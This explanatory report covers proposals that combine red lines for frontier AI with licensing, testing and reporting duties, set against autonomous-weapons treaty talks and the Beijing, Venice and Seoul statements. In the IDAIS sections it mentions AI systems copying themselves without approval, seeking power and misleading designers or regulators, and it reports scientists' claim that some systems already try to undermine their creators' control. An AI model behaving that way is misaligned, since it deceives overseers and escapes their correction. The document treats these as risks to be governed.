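# Proposals that pair red lines for frontier AI with licensing or safety duties, and how states have received them

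## Red lines, licences and what counts as state support

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Since 2023 scientists, campaigners, companies and legislators have proposed rules for such models, many of them in two parts. One part is a short list of absolute prohibitions, known as red lines, for instance on AI systems that copy themselves between servers outside human control or that help someone build a biological weapon. The other part covers the powerful models that stay legal, known as the regulated tier, and gives their developers duties such as obtaining a licence, testing before release or reporting accidents. Diplomats who negotiate over autonomous weapons use the term "two-tier approach" for the same split, which means prohibiting some systems and regulating all the others.

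It is unclear whether pairing red lines with licensing or safety duties wins over more governments than a ban alone. A government may endorse a ban on AI-designed plagues but dislike licensing, or already test models but refuse to forbid anything outright. Adding duties could attract states that would never sign a bare prohibition or drive away states that would have signed one. To find out, researchers would have to count support for the bans separately from support for the duties, which is hard because people use both "red line" and "support" loosely.

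### Red lines and capability thresholds

The idea of a red line draws heavily on arms control. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) compares red lines to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which rest on the view that some risks call for prohibition, not just management. An AI red line prohibits a use or behaviour regardless of what safeguards the developer offers. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched in 2025, likewise reserves the term for things "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances".

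A capability threshold is a measured level of ability at which stricter duties, or a prohibition, begin to apply. Crossing one usually triggers a demand for safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines it in its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) as a capability at which a model may pose unacceptable risk "absent mitigation measures". In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave 166 experts definitions of "capability threshold" and "red line" that differed only in whether mitigations are taken into account. They also warned that no definition of "red line" is universally accepted.

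A rule against "deploying a model that can self-replicate unless mitigated" is a hard case. It is worded as a prohibition but works as a threshold, because a developer could still deploy such a model on servers with no route to the outside world, provided somebody accepted that the isolation was good enough. Without "unless mitigated", the rule would be a red line. However well it isolated the model, the developer would have to either remove the ability or keep the model off the market. The two words also mean that someone must decide which mitigations are adequate, and the experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed mostly agreed that nobody yet knows. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds for risks that would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". On the definitions above, that is a promise of thresholds, although campaigners often cite it as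 a precedent for red lines.

Some qualifying phrases do not weaken a red line. In the IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Western and Chinese scientists proposed that no AI system should be able to copy itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The phrase helps define the forbidden act, much as "without the owner's consent" helps define theft, and no safeguard makes unapproved copying acceptable.

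Researchers disagree about whether such lines are wise. One former employee of a frontier lab, interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another interviewee objected that the more concrete a line is, the less closely it matches the danger that prompted it, a problem that seems familiar from other fields of regulation.

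### Uses and behaviours

Red lines come in two kinds. A use red line forbids using AI for a particular purpose, such as mass surveillance. A behaviour red line forbids building or releasing a system that can or does act in a particular way, such as breaking into computers. According to the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by members of its expert council on AI, the difference affects enforcement. Authorities normally enforce limits on human conduct after the fact, with penalties, but limits on a technology can also take effect beforehand, through design requirements and certification.

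Governments have far more experience prohibiting uses of AI than capabilities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the laws, bills and official guidance of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, among them the European Union, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. It identifies 127 prohibitions, of which 90 address a use, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome. About half of the use prohibitions are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions, and none of the 127 defines a level of capability at which it takes effect. Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 specify no way to detect a breach. A minister who speaks in favour of "AI red lines" may therefore mean something very different from a ban on self-replicating models.

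Behaviour red lines also differ in whether they forbid a model from being able to do something or only from doing it. A tester can check before release whether a model can copy itself, but if a rule forbids only the copying, the authorities have to wait until a model does it.

### Four duties, from weakest to strongest

Incident reporting requires a developer to tell an authority what went wrong. It gives a government the least power to stop harm, since the harm has already happened. Schwab and colleagues break the duty into four elements: a body that receives the report, an event that triggers it, a deadline, and a consequence for failing to report. Of the 27 reporting provisions they found, only three include both a deadline and a consequence.

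Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release. The government learns of the danger earlier, but it can act only if a law lets it. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a 30-day review window for new models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that companies take part voluntarily and the government gains no authority to block a launch. In the sample that Schwab and colleagues studied, eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds.

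A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Operators of nuclear power plants have to produce them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) stresses that the argument must conclude that the system is safe enough. A list of tests that the developer ran does not suffice. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. A government can stop a great deal of work this way, but only if a regulator must accept the safety case before work goes on, not just file it.

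Licensing goes further than the other duties because the developer needs official permission before training or releasing a covered model, and cannot proceed if the regulator does nothing. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) separates a licence to deploy from a licence to develop. The case for a development licence is that models can be stolen before release, and that companies use them internally well before the public sees them. The same paper would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a phased approach in which companies first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a safety case, and eventually need approval.

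Even the strictest licence differs from a red line, because a regulator can grant a licence.

### Why laws count training compute

Each of these duties needs a rule for which models it covers. Legislators have mostly chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risk, and California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, applies above 10^26.

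Compute is attractive as a threshold because it is quantifiable, outsiders can verify it, and a developer knows roughly how much a model will need before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model does. Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable, but compute is only loosely linked to danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls it a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and advises against basing high-stakes decisions on it directly. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed, but they were split on whether compute should serve even as a first filter. Respondents from companies leaned slightly against this, while the rest leaned in favour.

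Fixed compute triggers also go out of date. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A developer who needs 3 × 10^25 FLOP today would need 10^25 in a year at the slow end of that range, and 5 × 10^23 at the fast end, which is far below either legal trigger. The largest models also keep growing, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. A fixed trigger can thus cover too many models and still miss dangerous ones. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, adds that developers can increase a model's ability after training by letting it reason longer or try many answers, and that the existing triggers do not count this compute.

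### One model under different rules

The example model is an imaginary model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It copies its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to another server when someone tells it to, and it gives a novice some help with a pathogen.

The IDAIS statement requires human approval and assistance for an AI system to copy itself. The example model was ordered to copy itself, which is arguably approval, but it did so without help, so on a strict reading it crosses this red line. One of the sample red lines on the Global Call's website covers systems that can replicate "without explicit human authorization". The order seems to count as authorization, at least if the person who gave it had the right to, so the model may pass. It would still fail if tests showed that it could also copy itself unprompted.

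In the pathogen case, by contrast, the World Economic Forum's red line is stricter than IDAIS's. IDAIS would forbid systems that "substantially increase" the ability to design weapons of mass destruction, and "some help" may fall short of that. The Forum's version forbids facilitating such weapons for malicious actors, which could cover much smaller contributions. The Forum's paper concedes that this rule is hard to define, since what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and existing knowledge.

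The example model's treatment also depends on each regime's compute threshold. At 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the model is three times over the EU trigger, so it is legal there with extra duties, and it is well under California's. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would have an authority approve training runs in advance. Under a treaty of that kind, the developer would need approval only if the threshold were below 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Under a law that required only incident reporting, the developer could sell the model immediately and would have to notify the authorities if something went wrong.

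### Degrees of state support

Governments respond to proposals in ways that commit them to very different extents. The scale below runs from the weakest response to the strongest.

| Degree | What the government has done | What backing out would take |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | Nothing on the public record | Nothing |
| Mention in a speech | A serving representative has endorsed the idea in public | A different speech |
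| Signature of a non-binding text | It has joined a declaration in the state's name | Some embarrassment |
| Vote for negotiations | It has voted to start drafting international rules | Refusing the finished text |
| Binding law | It has enacted a statute or joined a treaty in force | Repeal or withdrawal |
| Enforcement | It has used that law against someone | Repeal, and dropping live cases |

Explicit rejection is recorded outside the scale because it reveals more about a government's position than silence does. Each proposal gets separate scores for its prohibitions and its duties, since a state's position on one may not reveal its position on the other. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, arguing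 that the country could lose access to foreign technology if it acted alone. That is an explicit rejection of a duty, but it leaves open whether Britain would sign a ban on self-replicating models.

The scale counts only what governments do, so it excludes much of the support that campaigns advertise. Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed the Global Call. Their signatures suggest that people who have run governments find the idea workable, but they don't commit Colombia or Ireland to anything. Each country stays at "no reply" until its serving government states a position.

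A diplomat's attendance at a workshop is harder to interpret. The Global Call's organisers report contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries. One of the meetings, in London in December 2025, brought together 76 experts from 16 countries under a rule against attributing remarks to speakers. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), The Future Society's account of that session, cautions that its red lines "do not represent full consensus among participants". Attendance shows that a ministry was interested enough to send someone, but an outsider cannot tell which official favoured which line, or whether any of them spoke on instructions.

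A government's signature is better evidence of state support, even on a text with no legal force, because someone with authority has agreed to specific wording in the state's name and other governments can quote it to later ministers. The signature counts only as support for what the text says, so a state that signs a declaration calling for safety tests has backed a duty, and its score for prohibitions does not change.

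## Autonomous weapons: banning some systems and regulating the rest

Diplomats have debated pairing bans with duties for longer on autonomous weapons than on any other use of AI. An autonomous weapon selects a target and applies force to it without human intervention. A person activates the weapon, but it then responds to what its sensors detect, so that person does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols.

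### How the two-tier approach arose

When the CCW's parties took up autonomous weapons in 2013, campaigners wanted a treaty banning all such weapons before armies fielded them. The United States, Russia and other states thought existing international humanitarian law was sufficient. That law, which governs conduct in war, already forbids attacks that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians.

In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC, proposed something in between. It asked states for two prohibitions. One covers unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The other covers weapons designed or used to apply force against people. All remaining autonomous weapons would stay legal within four kinds of limits:

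- on targets, for instance only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships
- on how long, how widely and on what scale a weapon operates
- on the situations of use, for instance only where no civilians are present
- on the human role, so that someone supervises the weapon and can step in or switch it off in time.

Under these rules, a ship could keep an automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles, as long as a sailor supervised it. A drone that targets soldiers by their body shape would be illegal even under close human supervision, so the second prohibition is a red line in the strict sense.

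Article 36, a British disarmament group, judged this structure as significant as the call for new law itself in *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told Defense One (2021) that the plan drew on both the campaigners and the US government, which had pushed for compliance with the existing laws of war. If states took up the plan, he expected them to argue next over what terms such as "unpredictable" mean.

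States also proposed banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest, but their proposals differed in content. In a 2022 working paper, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating the others. That ban is much narrower than the ICRC's. In 2023 a larger group, including Argentina, Costa Rica, Nigeria and the Philippines, submitted a draft protocol based on "meaningful human control".

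Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed the main rival text, also in 2023. Their draft articles also have two tiers, prohibitions and regulatory measures, but both are based on existing humanitarian law, and the prohibitions cover weapons that nobody could lawfully use anyway. Russia still held that no new instrument was necessary.

### Three votes in New York

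CCW decisions need consensus, so supporters of new rules also went to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. The Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons in each of the next three years.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting no | What the resolution asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
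| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Informal talks in New York |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Completion of the Geneva draft "with a view to future negotiations" |

The 2024 vote count comes from the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists that year's abstentions, which included China, India, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine. The record for 2025 is the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

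Small changes in the number of yes votes mean little. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee passed the resolution by 156 votes to 5, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, and less than four weeks later the full Assembly passed the same text with eight more yes votes. Changes among the major military powers matter more. The United States voted yes in 2023 and 2024 but no in 2025, and Israel moved from abstaining to voting no. India voted no in 2023, abstained in 2024, and neither voted no nor abstained in 2025. China abstained all three times.

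These votes don't show how many states would accept a prohibition, because none of the resolutions contained one. *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare, 2024) describes the 2024 resolution as providing for talks on the dangers of these weapons and on possible measures to control them. A government could vote for such talks while opposing every proposed measure. Even the 2025 resolution, which goes furthest of the three, mentions negotiations only as a later step.

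### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Meanwhile, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in Geneva had been drafting under a 2023 mandate to formulate by consensus the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty or guidelines. The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025) warned that no part had consensus until the whole text did. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the text fell short of the progress made in the discussions but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

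Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) then proposed that the CCW's review conference in November start those negotiations. In *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, Deen (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the delegates for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", which is the two-tier approach. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

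On 21 November the conference agreed to start developing international rules and gave the experts two years to draw up a text, but it did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass was half full or half empty.

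This decision only just counts as a vote for negotiations on the scale of state support. The United States and Russia both allowed it, though they might not have allowed a treaty mandate. But no government had to vote, and any of them can still reject the finished text or insist that it stay voluntary.

### Why a regulated tier might widen support

Supporters of the two-tier approach often treat it as the realistic route to a ban. Spelled out, the reasoning has three premises:

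1. Some states that oppose a total ban would accept rules on how armies build and use autonomous weapons.
2. A regulated tier gives those states a reason to join a treaty, and in joining it they also accept its prohibitions.
3. Each state that joins makes the ban stronger.

The conclusion is that a treaty that bans some systems and regulates the rest has a stronger ban than a treaty with only a ban. The record in Geneva supports parts of this reasoning and counts against others.

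### States that refuse a ban but accept rules

France and Germany never backed a total ban, but they helped write the 2022 proposal to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Automated Decision Research tracks government statements for the campaign against these weapons. Its *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 76 states in favour of negotiating on the basis of the GGE's draft. Some of the 76 had never called for a binding treaty.

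Adding regulation to a ban could put off the states with the most advanced weapons. Russia and the United States object to any new binding law, and the regulated tier would cover far more weapons than the ban. A ban on uncontrollable weapons would constrain their militaries little, because such weapons are of doubtful military use anyway. Requiring realistic testing, a limited area of operation and a supervisor for every autonomous weapon may be the greater burden.

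The US position has also changed. Under President Biden, the United States co-wrote the 2023 draft articles and voted for two General Assembly resolutions, which is consistent with refusing a ban but accepting some rules. By late 2026 it would accept only voluntary rules. A treaty designed around the US position in 2023 would no longer have matched that position by the time it was ready.

### Whether the rules bring states in

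Nobody has offered the same states both a bare ban and a two-tier treaty to compare their support, so the closest evidence is a before-and-after comparison. In 2020, before the ICRC's proposal, Human Rights Watch counted 30 countries in favour of a ban in its survey *Stopping Killer Robots*. By September 2026, Automated Decision Research counted 130 in favour of a legally binding instrument.

The rise is large, but several things changed at once. The later figure counts support for a treaty of any kind, which is easier to give than support for a ban. Drones also became central to the war in Ukraine in those years, which gave governments their own reasons to worry. More than 54 of the 130 states that want a treaty have not endorsed the GGE's draft, since only 76 states back it and some of those are not among the 130. Many of the states that have not endorsed the draft may simply not have stated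 a position on it.

Support for the draft itself grew from 46 states at the end of 2025 to 72 after the March 2026 session and 76 in September. Seventy of the 76 are parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 parties. A statement by the African parties as a group accounts for part of the growth. The draft had two tiers throughout, so its structure cannot explain why so many governments began to support it in 2026 and not before.

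Landmines are a better test, because states negotiated both kinds of treaty within two years. In 1996 the CCW's parties adopted a revised protocol that prohibits undetectable anti-personnel mines and regulates the others. Governments that thought this too weak negotiated outside the CCW and in 1997 concluded the Ottawa Convention, a total ban. More than 160 states joined the ban, while just over 100 joined the two-tier protocol. But the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan joined only the protocol.

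In the case of mines, the regulated tier brought in different states from the ban, including the largest holders of the weapon, but not more states overall. The numbers are not quite comparable, since only CCW members can join a CCW protocol, but they suggest that a simple count of signatures is the wrong measure for a weapon that only some states have.

### Where the line falls

A state that joins because it wants the rules also accepts the ban, but the ban matters only if it covers something the state might otherwise do. Much of the dispute in Geneva is therefore about definitions, as Scharre predicted. China is an extreme case. Its 2022 working paper divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and the unacceptable ones have features such as killing indiscriminately, being impossible to stop once launched, and learning in ways that exceed human expectations. Probably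 no army would want such a weapon. China can therefore support a ban of that kind without giving up anything it wants, and its support is little evidence of whether it would accept the ban the ICRC proposes.

Two lines are in dispute: an outer one between autonomous weapons and everything else, and an inner one between prohibited and regulated autonomous weapons. For the outer line, the GGE settled in September on "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target with lethal results, without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts had required the parts to be "functionally integrated". The chair said dropping this requirement made no real difference, but the legal scholar Aurel Sari doubts this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

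Suppose a surveillance drone films a road, a program on a distant server picks out a vehicle, and a missile battery fires at it. A different drone could supply the footage next time. Under the old wording, the drone counted as part of the weapon only if the battery could not work without it. Sari argues that the new wording, read literally, may count any sensor in the network as part of the weapon because it can contribute to a strike. Governments might then have to legally review equipment that is not itself a weapon, and it is unclear whether they meant to agree to that.

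The line between banned and regulated systems was no firmer. The July 2026 draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. It would largely leave each army to decide how well a commander must be able to anticipate those effects, and who checks.

### Whether more members make the ban stronger

The best evidence that holdouts weaken a ban also comes from landmines. As several countries prepared to leave the Ottawa Convention in 2025, the General Assembly passed a resolution supporting it by 159 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions. Russia, which had never joined the convention, cast the only vote against. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since withdrawn, citing the threat from Russia. A ban can evidently become too risky for a country to keep if it doesn't bind a dangerous neighbour, and a treaty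 that included Russia would have been more durable.

The CCW has a more encouraging precedent in its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently and obliges armies to take precautions when they use other lasers. This two-tier treaty was reached by consensus, and the United States, Russia and China all joined. However, the ban required armies to give up little, because they had hardly begun to field blinding lasers and kept the other lasers they valued, such as range-finders.

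But the consensus rule lets states weaken a ban before they decide whether to join it, because any one of the CCW's 128 parties can block a text. The most reluctant states also participate actively. At the March 2026 session, Russia spoke more often than any other country, by Automated Decision Research's count. Of the 26 most active countries, 13 supported a binding instrument, a smaller share than among all states, while 8 did not and 5 had declared no position. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes how some governments had earlier used procedure to delay debate, for instance by refusing to confirm the rules or keeping observers out.

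The search for consensus weakened the draft rules. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) compares the July draft with what the organisation had asked for. The draft left out its proposed prohibition on weapons that target people. It also dropped a rule, present in the December 2025 draft, that limited autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. That rule would protect, for instance, a civilian bus that soldiers used in the morning but that carries schoolchildren in the afternoon. The remaining prohibitions largely applied existing law, and the ICRC proposed additions so that the text would not "merely restate" it.

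The July draft had stricter requirements for the regulated tier. Armies would have had to test weapons in realistic and variable conditions, make sure they identify and engage targets predictably, and follow specific steps to keep human judgement and control. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), a report in the South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21, found that wording on human control and protection had since been dropped from the UN text.

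### Broader or deeper

Political scientists have studied this problem in treaties generally. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They argue that most states comply with most treaties because most treaties require little change. A deep treaty gives its members more reason to cheat and so needs stronger enforcement. They later extended the argument to membership. A treaty that starts with the keenest states and admits others gradually can end up with deeper commitments than one that admits every state at the start.

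Suppose three states would accept restrictions of strength 8, 7 and 6 on a ten-point scale. If all must agree on one level, they settle at 6, a total of 18 across the three. If a fourth state joins that will accept no more than 2, the common level falls to 2 and the total to 8, even though the treaty has more members.

Gilligan's *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) showed that this result depends on everyone having to adopt the same level. If a treaty lets members commit to different levels, the newcomer can accept 2 without lowering the first three from 6, for a total of 20.

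Gilligan's solution lets states accept different levels of commitment, whereas the two-tier approach varies the rules only by weapon. Every party to a two-tier treaty accepts the same prohibitions, so Gilligan's theory predicts that a reluctant member with a veto will weaken them for everyone. The GGE's drafts seem largely to fit that prediction. To use Gilligan's solution, negotiators could put the duties in a main text and the stricter bans in an optional protocol for willing states. CCW members can already choose which protocols to join, but they must adopt each protocol's text by consensus, so Russia could block a ban that it had no intention of joining. Supporters of a stricter ban would probably have to negotiate it outside the CCW, as supporters of the mine ban did.

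### What differs for frontier models

Armies buy and operate autonomous weapons, so a government can carry out much of a weapons treaty by giving orders to its own forces. Private companies build most frontier models, so a government that accepts a red line for these models must pass a law, find an authority able to inspect the work, and confront firms that it may regard as national assets. Its signature has less effect until the domestic law exists. Few countries have such firms, so even if all twenty jurisdictions in the review by Schwab and colleagues joined a ban, it would restrain very little training unless the United States and China joined too.

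The civilian value of frontier AI also changes the negotiation. A country can ban robots that hunt people without giving up any medicine or software, but a model that could help someone make a pathogen may also be useful to a hospital. Few governments would consider banning frontier models outright, so proponents do not need to offer a regulated tier as an alternative to a total ban. Instead, they have to persuade governments that already want some rules to accept a few absolute prohibitions as well.

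A compute threshold for frontier AI would also go out of date much faster than a description of an autonomous weapon. The GGE needed three years to agree on such a description, and left parts of it open. The estimates cited in *The Closing Window* imply that, over three years, the compute needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of between 27 and 216,000. If negotiators wrote a compute threshold into a treaty at the start of a process that long, the number would be wrong by the end, and under a consensus rule a single state could block a correction.

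## The scientists' statements from Beijing and Venice, and the Seoul commitments

In October 2023 four computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, hosted a meeting near Oxford with colleagues from China, the United States, Britain and elsewhere. It was the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of private meetings that each end with a statement for participants to sign. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five red lines. Ten weeks later, at a summit in Seoul, companies and governments addressed several of the same dangers but left out the prohibitions.

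### Five red lines and the duties around them

The IDAIS statement from Beijing would forbid the following:

- autonomous replication or improvement: no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist, and creating new systems of similar or greater ability counts too
- power seeking: no system should act to increase its power and influence unduly
- assisting weapon development: no system should make anyone substantially better at designing weapons of mass destruction, or breach the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons
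- cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

All five are behaviour red lines, but they have different triggers. The power-seeking line covers only what a system does, whereas the lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid the ability itself. The deception line also protects the other four, since a test result means little if the model can fool the tester. Regulators would have a lot to interpret in words such as "unduly" and "substantially".

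The scientists wanted governments to immediately start registering models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds, though they gave no numbers. Developers would have to use rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show that their systems would not cross the red lines. To bring in reluctant states, the scientists proposed making access to global markets depend on passing an international audit, which would compare each country's rules with a global standard. The mine and laser treaties had no comparable incentive for states that stayed out.

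At the third Dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, participants detailed the regulated tier further. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the organisers' account, presents the proposals as a way to prevent breaches of the Beijing red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) centres on early-warning thresholds, levels of ability which indicate that a model may cross a red line or come close. A model below these thresholds needs only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them must submit a "high-confidence safety case", which the scientists define as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. The scientists said that states should mandate regular testing and outside audits. They also offered states the option of requiring independent experts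 to approve the safety case before any further training or deployment, which would amount to licensing.

Under the Venice plan, developers would also monitor their models after release and build in automatic checks that shut a model down when someone uses it outside the conditions assumed in its safety case. National safety authorities would meet in a new international body to agree on registration, incident reporting and emergency plans. Governments and philanthropists would fund research into verification so that states could check each other's claims through audits, software logs or mechanisms on AI chips.

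The red lines still apply, because the safety case has to show that a system will not cross them. But the scientists wrote that the science needed to control advanced AI does not exist yet. If they are right, no developer can currently produce the safety case they ask for, and systems in the upper part of their regulated tier would in effect be temporarily banned.

At the fourth Dialogue, held in Shanghai in July 2025, participants stated that some existing systems were able and inclined to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, points out in its *Special Edition* (2025) on that month's events that earlier statements had placed such risks largely in the future. The scientists asked for safety assurance from developers, research into systems that are safe by design, and global red lines that outsiders can verify. IDAIS's *Bringing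 together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describes these red lines as limits on actions that AI must never take. The Beijing red lines had mostly forbidden abilities, which on a strict reading might have outlawed some models already on sale. Limits on actions avoid that problem but are harder to check before release.

### Who signed, and for whom

Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. No government signed any of them, but several signatories had government ties. Fu Ying was a former Chinese diplomat and foreign ministry official, according to a New York Times report on Venice reposted by Portside. Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi later joined the leadership of China's AI safety institute, CnAISDA, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Concordia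 AI reports that an official of China's economic planning agency has publicly confirmed that CnAISDA has government support.

Singapore came closest to an official signature. Lam Kwok-Yan, who heads its AI Safety Institute, signed in Beijing and Venice, and Ong Chen Hui, assistant chief executive of the country's infocomm and media authority, signed in Venice. Both are serving officials, but the statements came from experts rather than governments, so Singapore remains at "no reply" on the scale of state support. No serving American official signed either statement.

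The scientists also took their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Around the time of the Shanghai meeting, Hinton met Politburo member Chen Jining and a vice minister of science. The official summaries of those conversations mention safety but don't specify which risks were discussed. Private enthusiasm from unnamed officials counts for less than even a mention in a speech, because no one can hold a government to it.

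### The companies' conditional promise

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Samsung and China's Zhipu, had accepted voluntary commitments. The governments' text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable".

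Those three words about mitigation change what happens when a model reaches the threshold. Suppose tests show that a model can carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself. Under the Beijing statement, such a system should not exist, whereas the Seoul commitments let the developer continue if it applies safeguards and estimates that the remaining risk is below the threshold. The developer has to stop only if no safeguard is good enough. The text comes closest to a red line here, with the companies promising "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

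The company itself chooses the threshold, measures the model against it and decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, with input from its home government "as appropriate". It may define the threshold partly by the safeguards in place, so that a model with a good filter never reaches it. Another clause allows a company's approach to all of these commitments, including the promise to halt, to "evolve", provided that it explains the change in public.

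A reasonable argument for a conditional rule is that a flat ban on the ability to find security flaws would take a useful tool from the people who repair them. The Venice statement also allowed for safeguards within its regulated tier, but it required developers to persuade auditors and possibly a panel of experts, whereas the Seoul commitments let companies judge for themselves.

### What the ministers signed

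A day later, 27 countries and the European Union signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised that severe risks could come from AI that can meaningfully help non-state actors make, obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, and from AI that can evade human oversight, for instance through deception or through replication "without explicit human approval or permission".

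That last phrase is very close to the wording from Beijing, and three of the five Beijing lines, all except power seeking and cyberattacks, have some counterpart in the ministers' text. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", and aimed to have proposals ready before the French summit. They did not forbid any of the abilities they listed. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* took the thresholds to mean red lines, and other readers could easily have done the same.

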